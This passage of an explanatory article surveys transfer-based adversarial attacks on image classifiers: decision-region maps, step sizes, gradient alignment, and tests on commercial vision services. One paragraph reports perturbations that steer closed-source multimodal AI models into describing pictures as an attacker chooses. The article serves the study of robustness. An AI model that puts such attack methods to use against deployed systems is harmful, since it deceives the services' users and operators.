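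For example, suppose the correct class scores 10 at the original picture, the runner-up scores 8 and a distant rival scores 2. For each unit moved to the left, the correct class's score rises by 0.01, the runner-up's falls by 0.02 and the distant rival's rises by 0.06.

| Position | Correct class | Runner-up | Distant rival | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to the right (the attack) | 9.3 | 9.4 | −2.2 | 48% |
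| Original picture | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 70 to the left | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 97% |
| 170 to the left | 11.7 | 4.6 | 12.2 | 38% |

The attack reaches the boundary with the runner-up class after 67 units. In the opposite direction, the correct class's probability peaks at about 69 units, and the distant rival overtakes the correct class at 160 units. The gradient of the log-probability reverses at the peak, although every score changes linearly with distance.

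In a real network the scores are also nonlinear, which can turn the gradient further. Liu and colleagues plotted the scores of the correct class and of the leading labels along the FG line, and they cite these plots as evidence that moving left stops raising the correct class's probability. They write that the gradient's direction changes "dramatically" at larger distances, but they don't report the angle, or how much of the change comes from the nonlinear scores and how much from the shifting weights of the rivals.

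The gradient may change direction very little close to the picture. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports how much gradients change over a step within an attack's size limit, averaged over the test pictures of ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks behaved almost linearly, whether the step followed the gradient or a random direction. This is consistent with the maps, since the leftward boundary may lie well beyond the length of a normal attack step.

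*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports less clear-cut results for multi-step attacks, which recompute the gradient at each step. In an ordinarily trained network, the cosine between successive gradients was moderate at first and fell as the attack went on. In a network trained on perturbations of up to 0.1, it stayed high throughout. These attacks follow a bending path, so the figures don't apply directly to a straight line, but they suggest that the gradient at the original picture becomes a poorer guide with distance from that picture.

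### A hole and several intervals

Liu and colleagues found a hole in the ground-truth region, and a straight line that leaves the region and enters it again. Linear scores could produce everything else on the maps so far, but not these two features. In a linear classifier, each rival class has a flat boundary with the correct class, and the ground-truth region is whatever lies on the correct side of all these boundaries. Such a region can be closed on every side and narrower in one direction than in another. But it is always convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which rules out both holes and re-entry.

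On VGG-16's map, the area labelled "anemone fish" contains a hole, a small patch where VGG-16 predicts something else. The other four networks, the ResNets and GoogLeNet, have no such hole on this plane and classify the same images correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that holes of this kind may partly explain why very small perturbations fool the network they were computed on but rarely fool others.

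The explanation is reasonable, but the map is weak evidence for it. The plane follows VGG-16's gradient, so we would expect it to show VGG-16's own quirks. ResNet-50 might well show a hole on a plane drawn along its own gradient.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used another method to find errors that only the surrogate makes. They added noise to a photograph 1,000 times, computed the gradient of the surrogate, ResNet-34, on each noisy copy and averaged the results. They used this average as the horizontal axis of a plane and the part of the ordinary gradient perpendicular to it as the vertical axis. ResNet-34 made errors after a small step along either axis. The victim, DenseNet-121, was easily fooled along the horizontal axis, but even a large step along the vertical axis didn't change its prediction.

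The ordinary gradient therefore contained a part that caused errors in both networks and a part that caused errors only in the surrogate. This plane is also based on a single photograph, but it makes the surrogate-only errors seem less like a peculiarity of one map. It also suggests that these errors can fill a whole direction rather than only a small patch.

A hole in a slice also doesn't have to be a sealed pocket in the full space. If a loaf of bread has a tunnel running through it, each slice has a hole, though the tunnel is open at both ends. The patch on VGG-16's map could likewise be a cross-section of a much larger region of the wrong class that extends into the other 150,526 dimensions.

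In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of pictures that CaffeNet, an older ImageNet network, assigned to the same class, and searched for a path between them that never left the class. Where a straight line failed, the algorithm moved its midpoint back into the class and tried again on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, 1,000 pairs in which one picture belonged to the class only because of an adversarial perturbation, and 1,000 in which one was perturbed random noise. The algorithm found a path every time. It checked only sample points along each path, and the network was CaffeNet rather than VGG-16, but the result counts against the idea that adversarial pictures sit in regions cut off from the rest of their class.

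The same experiments showed that the regions are not convex. A straight line between two photographs of one class stayed in that class about 80% of the time. In one example that Fawzi and colleagues drew, the line passed through four other classes before returning to the original class.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when they followed VGG-16's gradient away from one photograph and recorded only whether ResNet-152 was right. As the step grew longer, ResNet-152's prediction soon became wrong, then correct, wrong, correct, and finally wrong. They count four separate intervals of error, though the sequence they describe contains only three. With either count, the region of correct classification is not convex.

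The intervals also affect how researchers should look for the shortest successful step. A binary search starts with one length that fails and one that succeeds, tests the length halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. This is fast, but it reliably finds the shortest successful step only if there is a single crossing. Suppose the victim errs at lengths from 4 to 7, from 12 to 15, and everywhere above 25. A binary search between 0 and 64 tests 32, which succeeds, then 16 and 24, which both fail, and closes in on 25, even though the shortest successful step is 4.

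Liu and colleagues therefore used a linear search, testing step lengths in increments of 0.1, starting with the smallest. In the example, the search would stop after about 40 tests. It can still miss an interval narrower than 0.1, but not a wider one. A longer step isn't always better. In the example, a step of 5 fools the victim but a step of 10 does not.

Two years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They followed the sign of a network's own gradient away from a handwritten 4, in both directions, and found that the scores changed in nearly straight segments. The errors occurred in broad, continuous stretches, "not in fine pockets". They were arguing against the idea that adversarial pictures are scattered through the space like rational numbers among the reals, and the few intervals of error on ResNet-152's line are far from that kind of scatter.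 The experiments also differ in ways that could matter. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a digit with ten possible classes on the network that supplied the gradient, while ResNet-152's line shows a photograph with 1,000 possible classes on a different network from the one that supplied the gradient.

### How much can one picture and one random axis show?

All five maps show the same anemone fish, the same gradient and the same random direction. Their general outline, a central area that is narrower along the gradient, is the feature best supported by other evidence. Liu and colleagues also tested 100 random noise patterns on each of the 100 pictures at every noise strength. At an RMSD of about 24, each network still classified at least two thirds of the noisy pictures correctly. The long vertical extent of the maps is therefore not specific to the one random direction shown.

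David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow drew the same kind of plane for many randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures, and *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces a set of these plots. Each plot is a small square with the network's fast gradient direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. Within these squares the boundary is close to a straight line. The squares extend only as far as the perturbation limit, so they can't show whether the boundary closes around the picture farther out, and they don't show a second network.

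According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), slices through the same network around the same picture can show a boundary anywhere from nearly flat to strongly curved, depending on the axes. If both axes are random, the boundary is usually far from the picture.

A random second axis also tends to make the boundary look flatter than it is in its most curved directions. In the 2017 work on classification regions, the researchers measured how sharply the boundary bends at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. For both networks they tested, it was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in only a few, so a random direction consists mostly of flat ones. Paiton and colleagues also measured more curvature among the directions that lead to the nearest boundaries than among random ones. The smooth outlines on the anemone fish maps are probably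 typical of planes with a random second axis, but they show little about the most curved directions.

A tidy slice can also miss the nearest boundary altogether. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew planes through three points: a clean picture, a noisy copy that the network got wrong, and an adversarial version. In the planes they highlight, the two errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. If the edge really is flat in every dimension, the error rate under noise determines its distance from the picture:

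$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At an error rate of 1%, the boundary should be about 2.33$\sigma$ away. Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error they could find for many CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, and most of the distances were close to the prediction.

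But one of their examples shows that a single plane can be misleading. When noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network classified it as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about eight times closer, where the network predicted "indri", a kind of lemur. The slice marks a different error. They also published slices with more complicated shapes.

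Researchers colour a plane by testing a grid of points, so they can miss anything smaller than the gaps, such as a hole between neighbouring points. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses a plane much like that of Wu and colleagues, with a grid of 41 by 41 points, or 1,681 pictures.

Clipping is another problem, because it moves a picture off the plane. Paiton and colleagues checked the effect on 100 MNIST digits, using two earlier methods that relied on perpendicular directions. After clipping, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. Digits are probably a bad case, because most of their pixels are already fully black or white. In their own maps, Paiton and colleagues shade the parts of the plane outside the valid range.

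Their study is also the best available check on whether a few slices represent the region fairly. To see what lies between the 50 perpendicular directions they had found for each CIFAR-10 picture, they mixed the directions at random, 100 mixtures at a time, and measured the distance to the boundary along each mixture. The distances grew smoothly and slowly as they mixed in more directions. They then drew planes through the farthest boundary point they had found, which should show the region at its most irregular. In some of these planes the region stretched much farther between two of the directions than along either one, but this was the less common pattern.

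Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial pictures are not isolated points and that the nearby boundary is not a set of sharp spikes. Their measurements support this for the main boundary, though they left out every mixture whose boundary point fell outside the valid pixel range. In some cases this left only about 40% of the mixtures, and the missing ones probably had longer distances to the boundary. They also located the boundary by binary search, which returns one crossing for each direction. It can miss a hole like VGG-16's or an interval like those on ResNet-152's line, so it can't be used to measure how common such gaps are inside the region.

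## How large must the step be, and how often does it fool another network?

A step along the surrogate's gradient usually has to be much longer to fool a victim network as well than to fool the surrogate alone. A perturbation that fools the surrogate every time may have almost no effect on other networks, and the steps that transfer well are often large enough to see.

### Small perturbations rarely transfer

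Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of step in 2016, using the five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs described earlier. They first used an optimiser that alters a picture through many small updates. Its perturbations had an average RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 and always fooled the network they came from, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the altered pictures correctly.

They then took a single step about 15 to 20 times that size. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The last column averages over every pairing of a surrogate with a different victim or, for noise, over all five networks.

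| Perturbation | RMSD | Surrogate still correct | Other networks still correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, small updates | 1.2–1.6 | 0% | 84–100% | 92.1% |
| One FG step | about 23.5 | 1–5% | 7–25% | 17.6% |
| One FGS step | about 23.1 | 0–13% | 8–46% | 26.5% |
| Gaussian noise | about 23.6 | no surrogate | 67–86% | 77.5% |

The optimiser and the single FG step also differ in direction, but size seems to account for most of the difference in transfer. When Liu and colleagues let the optimiser make changes with an RMSD of about 23, its perturbations transferred roughly as well as those from the FG step.

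One FG step caused errors in 82% of cases, while noise of nearly the same size caused them in 23%. The surrogate's gradient therefore carries a lot of information about where other networks err. But noise of this size still made GoogLeNet misclassify a third of the pictures, and noise with an RMSD of 36.5 made it misclassify 64%, so some of the errors after a large gradient step may have little to do with the gradient.

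FG also beat FGS on average. A sign step usually has to be somewhat longer than an FG step to lower the surrogate's margin by the same amount, and Liu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for FG's advantage on victims. With only 100 pictures, though, a gap of a few percentage points between two pairs of networks is weak evidence of a real difference.

Even a successful step often leaves the correct class near the top of the victim's ranking. After the FG step, the correct class was among the victim's five most probable classes for 19% to 53% of the pictures, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker who needs to push the correct class out of the top five has a harder task than one would expect from the table.

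### The shortest step that fools both networks

A test at one fixed size doesn't show how far each picture has to move. For this, Liu and colleagues define the minimal transferable distortion. Let $\delta$ be the attack direction computed on the surrogate $f_s$, let $f_v$ be the victim, and let $x_B$ be the picture after a step of length $B$ along $\delta$, with clipping. The shortest transferable step is

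$$B^* = \min\{B > 0 : f_s(x_B) \neq y \ \text{and}\ f_v(x_B) \neq y\}$$

The minimal transferable RMSD is the RMSD between $x_{B^*}$ and the original picture. Both networks must err at length $B^*$, so $B^*$ is at least as long as each network's shortest fooling step. It can be longer than both, because a network can return to the correct class as the step grows. For example, if the surrogate errs at lengths from 2 to 5 and again from 9 upwards, and the victim errs from 6 upwards, then $B^*$ is 9.

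Liu and colleagues measured this distance from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 with the linear search described earlier. FG found a transferable version of every picture by an RMSD of 80.91, and FGS by 86.56. These figures are for the picture that needed the largest step, and most pictures needed a far smaller one. After an FG step with an RMSD of about 23.7, ResNet-152 still classified 20 of the 100 pictures correctly and VGG-16 classified one correctly, so at least 79 pictures had a transferable version at roughly that size or below.

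The 100% success rate is therefore less impressive than it sounds. An RMSD of 81 is nearly a third of the brightness range, and the noise tests suggest that almost any disturbance that large would cause many errors. Results from the middle of the distribution are better evidence of transfer than those from its far end.

### How visible is the change?

A sign step of 16 turns a plain grey wall with a brightness of 128 into a speckle of 112s and 144s. People can see the grain but can still name the object in the photograph. A sign step of 4 gives values of 124 and 132, which are much harder to notice. A step of any given size is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel or leaves, so a numerical limit on the step only roughly limits how visible the change is.

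An FG step with an RMSD of 23.5 changes some pixel values far more than others. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about one value in twenty changes by more than 46. Such a step far exceeds a maximum-norm limit of 16, and even an FGS step with an RMSD of 23 exceeds it. Liu and colleagues therefore measured their success rates using larger changes than most researchers now allow.

### One sign step against current networks

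For a benchmark published in February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues took 1,000 photographs compatible with ImageNet's labels and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. They computed perturbations on a surrogate network, a ResNet-50, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. They tested the altered photographs on the surrogate and on twelve other systems.

Four of the thirteen systems are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Four are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another; some of these also have convolutional layers. The other five each include a defence. AT is an adversarially trained network. HGD and NRP use an additional network to clean the picture before classifying it, and DiffPure cleans it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. RS (randomised smoothing)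 classifies many noisy copies of the picture and picks the most common answer.

| System | Kind | Error rate after one sign step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Convolutional | 49.2% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 54.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 48.2% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 32.8% |
| ViT | Transformer | 11.9% |
| PiT | Transformer | 14.1% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 18.7% |
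| Swin | Transformer | 19.4% |
| AT | Defence | 40.0% |
| HGD | Defence | 8.8% |
| RS | Defence | 26.8% |
| NRP | Defence | 53.1% |
| DiffPure | Defence | 15.8% |

After a single step from a convolutional surrogate, the three convolutional target networks misclassified 45% of the pictures on average, and the four transformers 16%. Such a step is still a serious threat to other convolutional networks, but a much weaker one to transformers.

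The defences are harder to judge because the benchmark's formula counts every wrong label, including those on pictures that a system would have misclassified anyway. The results table doesn't give error rates for unaltered pictures, but many weak attacks that work in quite different ways all gave AT an error rate between 39% and 41%. Most likely, AT gets nearly 40% of unaltered pictures wrong and the sign step adds almost no errors. RS's error rate also barely changes between weak attacks. This suggests that AT and RS have high error rates mostly because they are inaccurate rather than easy to attack.

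Some of the transformers' errors after an attack may also be mistakes they would make on clean pictures. The weakest attacks in the table left ViT with an error rate of 7.5%, so its error rate on clean pictures is probably no higher than that. The attack may therefore have caused anywhere from about 4 to 12 percentage points of the 11.9% error rate after one sign step.

### Why a victim can err more often than the surrogate

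VGG-16 erred more often than ResNet-50, which seems strange because ResNet-50's gradient set the direction of the step. In Liu and colleagues' one-step tests, the substitute network always made more errors than any other network. Some of VGG-16's extra errors may again be ordinary mistakes, since it is the less accurate network. But ResNet-50's error rate also needs explaining, because the network still classified half the pictures correctly after the step.

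When the attack took ten smaller steps within the same limit and recomputed the gradient each time, it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the pictures. The limit was therefore large enough for nearly every picture to be misclassified, but a single step along the first gradient often missed the changes that would do it.

The gradient describes the surrogate only near the original picture, and a step of 16 can be many times longer than the surrogate's own distance to the boundary. Suppose that after a sign step of size $\epsilon$ the two margins are

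$$m_{\text{surrogate}} = 8 - 5\epsilon + 0.3\epsilon^2, \qquad m_{\text{victim}} = 8 - 0.6\epsilon$$

The surrogate's margin initially falls more than eight times as fast as the victim's and reaches zero at a step of about 1.8. But it soon levels off and then rises, and the surrogate is correct again from about 14.9 onwards. The victim's margin falls slowly and steadily and reaches zero at 13.3. At a step of 3, only the surrogate errs; at 14, both networks err; and at 16, only the victim does.

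These curves are invented, but real networks can behave similarly. As described earlier, ResNet-152 sometimes returns to the correct class as an image moves along VGG-16's gradient.

Newer training methods may have made ResNet-50 harder to fool. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that the ResNets in torchvision, a widely used software library, now come with parameters from training on more heavily altered pictures, which makes them more robust. They recommend these parameters for evaluations. A sign step fooled Liu and colleagues' older ResNet-50 on 90% of pictures at an RMSD of 23, but fooled Wang, Ge and colleagues' newer one on only 49% at a limit of 16. The smaller step must account for some of this difference, and the new parameters would help explain it too if their surrogate used them.

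### Large limits and plain distortion

A high success rate at 16/255 may partly reflect how badly the perturbation spoils the picture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a large perturbation can lower the accuracy of many networks even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend a limit of 4/255 and count only pictures that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

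They applied these rules to 500 pictures, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin as the victims. Their simplest attack, which took ten gradient steps, fooled the victims on an average of 6.2% of the pictures at a limit of 16/255 and 2.8% at 4/255. The most successful attack, which was far more elaborate, dropped from 71.9% to 14.3%. Nearly all the attacks still fooled the surrogate on more than 95% of the pictures at the smaller limit, so the drop mostly reflects weaker transfer. The comparison includes no single-step attack, so it doesn't show how often one sign step of 4/255 transfers.

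In Liu and colleagues' tests, noise with an RMSD of 4.9 made their networks misclassify 1% to 3% of the pictures, about as much as the ten-step attack achieved at 4/255. The networks are different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the simplest attack transferred at all at that limit. The case for real transfer is stronger at the larger limit, at least between convolutional networks. Noise with an RMSD of 16 would have fooled the 2016 VGG-16 on roughly 14% of pictures, going by the measurements on either side of that size, whereas the sign step in the 2026 benchmark gave VGG-16 an error rate of 54.6%.

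Gaussian noise is a lenient comparison, however, because a gradient perturbation has patterns that could disturb a network more than noise does, even when they are unrelated to the picture's nearest boundary. A stricter test would add a perturbation computed for a different photograph.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also report that the same ten-step attack at 16/255 fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of pictures when the surrogate was an adversarially trained Swin network. They take the jump from 6.2% to 78.5% as a sign that the usual test can exaggerate transfer. It could equally mean that this surrogate's gradients point towards weaknesses that many networks share. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

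*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers have moved from a limit of 16/255 towards 8/255 and 4/255 because the larger limit has become fairly easy for strong attacks. Attackers also have a practical reason to prefer small changes, since software can spot large ones more easily. The paper tested a detector by measuring the probability that it would rate a random perturbed picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Averaged over the attacks, this probability was 0.86 at 4/255 and 0.94 at both 8/255 and 16/255.

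The size of the step matters less for some networks than for others. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical image classifiers at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. Over that whole range, transfer succeeded in 75.5% to 79.0% of cases between convolutional networks and in 91.4% to 92.8% for transformers. Perhaps these networks' boundaries are so close to the images that a step of 2/255 already fools nearly every network that can be fooled. If so, the success rate should eventually drop at even smaller limits.

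Saving a picture rounds its pixel values, which also affects small perturbations the most. Wang, Ge and colleagues observe that several studies skip this step, and recommend saving every picture as a PNG or JPEG before the test.

### Shared training data and known labels

In most laboratory tests, the surrogate and the victim are trained on the same ImageNet photographs with the same 1,000 classes. A real attacker may know neither the victim's training data nor its list of labels. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) list earlier attacks by whether the two networks shared data or labels, and find that they shared one or both in nearly all the tests.

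To measure the effect, the researchers collected about two million pictures from Flickr, Google and similar services and trained their own surrogates on a small part of them. These surrogates sorted images into between 2 and 25 classes. The researchers then trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations, to fool a group of surrogates, and tested its output on ordinary ImageNet networks. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with ready-made ImageNet networks as surrogates.

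| Group of surrogates | Drop in victims' accuracy, separate data and about 25 classes | Drop in victims' accuracy, same data and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 57.1 points | 67.5 points |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1 points | 71.9 points |

Shared data and labels thus increased the drop in accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, but most of the drop remained without them. The attack was much weaker with surrogates that could distinguish only two classes. A single surrogate of this kind lowered the victims' accuracy by 20.5 points, and a group of three lowered it by 33.6.

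The experiment changed both the data and the labels, so their effects can't be separated. The ImageNet surrogates had also learned from far more pictures, which may itself have made them better surrogates. The perturbations came from a generator rather than a single gradient step, so the figures may not apply to FG or FGS. In Szegedy and colleagues' early MNIST experiment, the networks had the same labels but different training pictures, and the smallest perturbations transferred much less well.

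Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the roles, using ImageNet networks as surrogates to attack their own. The attack lowered accuracy by an average of 31 points for victims with two classes, 38 points for those with 14, and 50 points for those with 25. Networks with fewer classes were harder to fool, perhaps because they have fewer wrong classes that can outscore the correct one. Success rates on ImageNet therefore probably overstate the danger to a system that only has to answer yes or no.

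A single success rate can also hide differences between pictures. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found that researchers make very different assumptions about what the attacker knows. They criticise evaluations that report only an overall success rate, without showing how it varies between pictures and tasks. An attacker who can choose among many photographs needs only one that works, but success with one particular photograph depends on its margin.

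### Tests on commercial services

An attacker loses several of these advantages against a commercial service, because its network, training data and labels are all unknown. Liu and colleagues submitted pictures to Clarifai.com, an image-labelling service, without using its answers to build a substitute network. They tested 100 untargeted pictures made with VGG-16 and 100 made with a group of four networks. The perturbations came from the optimiser rather than a single step, and had an RMSD of about 17 to 23. Liu and colleagues report that "most" of the pictures in both sets fooled the service, but give no exact figure.

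The researchers do give figures for another 200 pictures, which they made for targeted attacks. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of those made with VGG-16 and 76% of those made with a group of networks. They had to judge each case by eye, because Clarifai returns loose tags instead of ImageNet classes. For example, it tagged an unaltered photograph of a viaduct "bridge", "sight", "arch", "river" and "sky".

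The best evidence on single steps against deployed services comes from *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on the image services of Amazon, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. For each of two tasks, the researchers tested 36,000 perturbed pictures, made from 200 originals with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. Their surrogates for object recognition were trained on only ten classes, with about 500 pictures each. The attacks transferred poorly on average, but some combinations worked reliably, and the researchers recommend the fast gradient sign step for object recognition.

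They also found that the Euclidean length of a perturbation predicted transfer much better than its largest change to any pixel value. Perturbations with a high maximum but a short Euclidean length sometimes transferred poorly. RMSD is proportional to Euclidean length, so this finding supports Liu and colleagues' choice of measure. It also means two attacks with the same limit of 16/255 may not be equally strong, since one may produce perturbations with a much shorter Euclidean length than the other.

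Commercial services make it difficult even to define an error. When Mao and colleagues showed Amazon's service a baseball, it ranked "baseball" below broader labels such as "sports", which are also correct. Researchers have dealt with this in different ways:

- *StyLess* (2023) counts any change in the service's top label as a success. Its attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, changed the top label of Google Cloud Vision for 75.6% and 85.2% of 1,000 pictures.
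- *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) applies a similar rule to Google, Baidu and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Under such a rule, a change from "dog" to "puppy" could count as a success.
- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also uses a stricter rule, under which the correct label must be missing from Baidu's top five. It reports a lead of at least 5% over rival attacks, but on only 60 pictures, where 5% is three pictures.

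*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) also reports attacks on Google's service, with untargeted success rates from 50.6% to 86.6% depending on the attack. These attacks and those in the list above are all more elaborate than a single gradient step, so none of the figures estimates the success rate of FG or FGS.

Ordinary mistakes can inflate the results here too. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) is unusual in reporting how accurately services label clean pictures. Alibaba labelled 81.3% of them correctly, Huawei 64.3%, Baidu 48.5% and Tencent 47.0%, an average of about 60%. After one of the simpler multi-step attacks, the average fell to 31%. Counting every wrong label as a success would give a success rate of 69%, although the services got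 about 40% of the pictures wrong before the attack.

The most recent tests target general-purpose AI models that accept pictures. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with perturbations built up over 300 steps. The attacks tried to make the models describe a picture in a way the attacker had chosen, which is harder than causing any error. The average success rate was 4% at a limit of 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. An attack that transfers reliably to these models still needs a fairly large change to the picture, as it did with Liu and colleagues' networks ten years earlier.

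## If two networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular, why does the step fool both?

The gradient alignment of two networks is the cosine of the angle between their gradients at the same picture. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues averaged it over their 100 photographs for each of the ten pairs of ImageNet networks. The averages ran from 0.01 to 0.04, or angles of about 88 to 89 degrees.

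One FG step with an RMSD of about 23.5 along the surrogate's gradient fooled the other networks in 82% of cases, even though a small step should barely change the victim's loss when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. This is partly because the steps that transfer are long, and a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients is large in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The rest of the explanation depends on how the victim's gradient changes further along the step.

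### How large is an alignment of 0.02?

Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 1/388, or 0.0026, so an alignment of 0.02 on a single picture is about eight times what chance would produce. An average over 100 pictures is even harder to explain by chance, because if the networks' gradients were unrelated, positive and negative cosines would cancel and the average would typically be within about 0.0003 of zero. Even the smallest of Liu and colleagues' averages is far outside that range.

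Another way to judge the figure is by how many tests an attacker would need to do equally well without a surrogate. If the attacker can see the victim's loss, they can measure how it changes along random directions and combine the results into an estimate of the gradient. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) analyses this method. Its formulas imply that $q$ random directions give a squared cosine of about $q/N$, where $N$ is the number of values in the picture. Reaching a cosine of 0.02 therefore takes about 60 directions for each picture of 150,000 values. The paper's own attack combines such tests with a surrogate's gradient. For pictures with 270,000 values and 50 tests, the best combination gives the tests no weight once the cosine between the surrogate's and victim's gradients reaches about 0.019.

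Other researchers have found similar alignments between the gradients of ImageNet networks with different designs. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports an alignment of 0.016 between Inception-v3 and its successor Inception-v4, and only 0.0021 between Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained network. Networks with the same design can be much better aligned, even when they are trained from different random starting points (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020, *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*).

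| Pair of networks | Average alignment | Typical size of a random cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Five ImageNet networks (Liu and colleagues) | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.0026 |
| Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.016 | 0.0019 |
| Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained network (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Two ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 (Jalwana and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| Two ResNet-32s, CIFAR-10 (Jalwana and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.018 |
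| Two VGG-11s, CIFAR-10 (Jalwana and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.018 |

The random cosine is larger for CIFAR-10 because its pictures have only 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 pairs still have cosines 7 to 21 times the random one, so two networks of the same design have more in common there than chance would produce.

### The linear account of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how alignment should affect an attack. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss and $g_v$ for the gradient of the victim's. An FG step of length $r$ moves the picture by $r\,g_s/\|g_s\|_2$. If the victim is nearly linear over this distance, its loss rises by

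$$\Delta \ell_v \approx r\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|_2} = r\,\|g_v\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\cos\theta$ is the gradient alignment. The rise depends on the length of the step, the size of the victim's gradient and the alignment. The size of the surrogate's gradient drops out, because FG rescales the step to a fixed length.

A step along the victim's own gradient has a cosine of 1 with that gradient, so the cosine for a transferred step gives its effect as a fraction of the direct step's. At a cosine of 0.02, a transferred step raises the victim's loss by 2% as much as a direct step of the same length. For the sign step, the rise is $\epsilon\sum_i \text{sign}(g_{s,i})\,g_{v,i}$, where $g_s$ is the substitute's gradient and $g_v$ is the victim's. Every pixel value where the two gradients have the same sign therefore adds to the victim's loss, and every other one subtracts from it.

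Demontis and colleagues tested the roles of gradient size and alignment on MNIST pictures of the digits 8 and 9. They used six kinds of classifier, including linear models, neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained two versions of each kind, one with strong regularisation, which favours simpler, smoother functions, and one with weak or no regularisation. The surrogates and victims learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the researchers repeated everything ten times with different splits of the data. Their attacks took many small steps instead of one.

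The results for gradient size fit the formula. In each of the five kinds of classifier that have gradients, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and made more errors under direct attack. This comparison used a Euclidean length of 1, which is an RMSD of about 9 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Gradient size isn't a reliable guide to vulnerability across different kinds of classifier, however. One of the logistic classifiers had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. This is expected from the formula for the distance to the boundary, since doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles both its gradient and its margin without moving the boundary.

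As expected, the better aligned two classifiers were, the more similar the perturbations computed on them were, and the closer the transfer attack came to the direct attack's error rate. Both correlations were statistically significant. The researchers found much the same with Android malware. There, each input records whether an app has a certain feature, and the attacker could add up to 30 features.

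These are good tests of the principle, but they don't show that it works at the alignments found on ImageNet. Both tasks had only two classes and at most 5,000 input features. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036, which is larger than nearly all of Liu and colleagues' averages.

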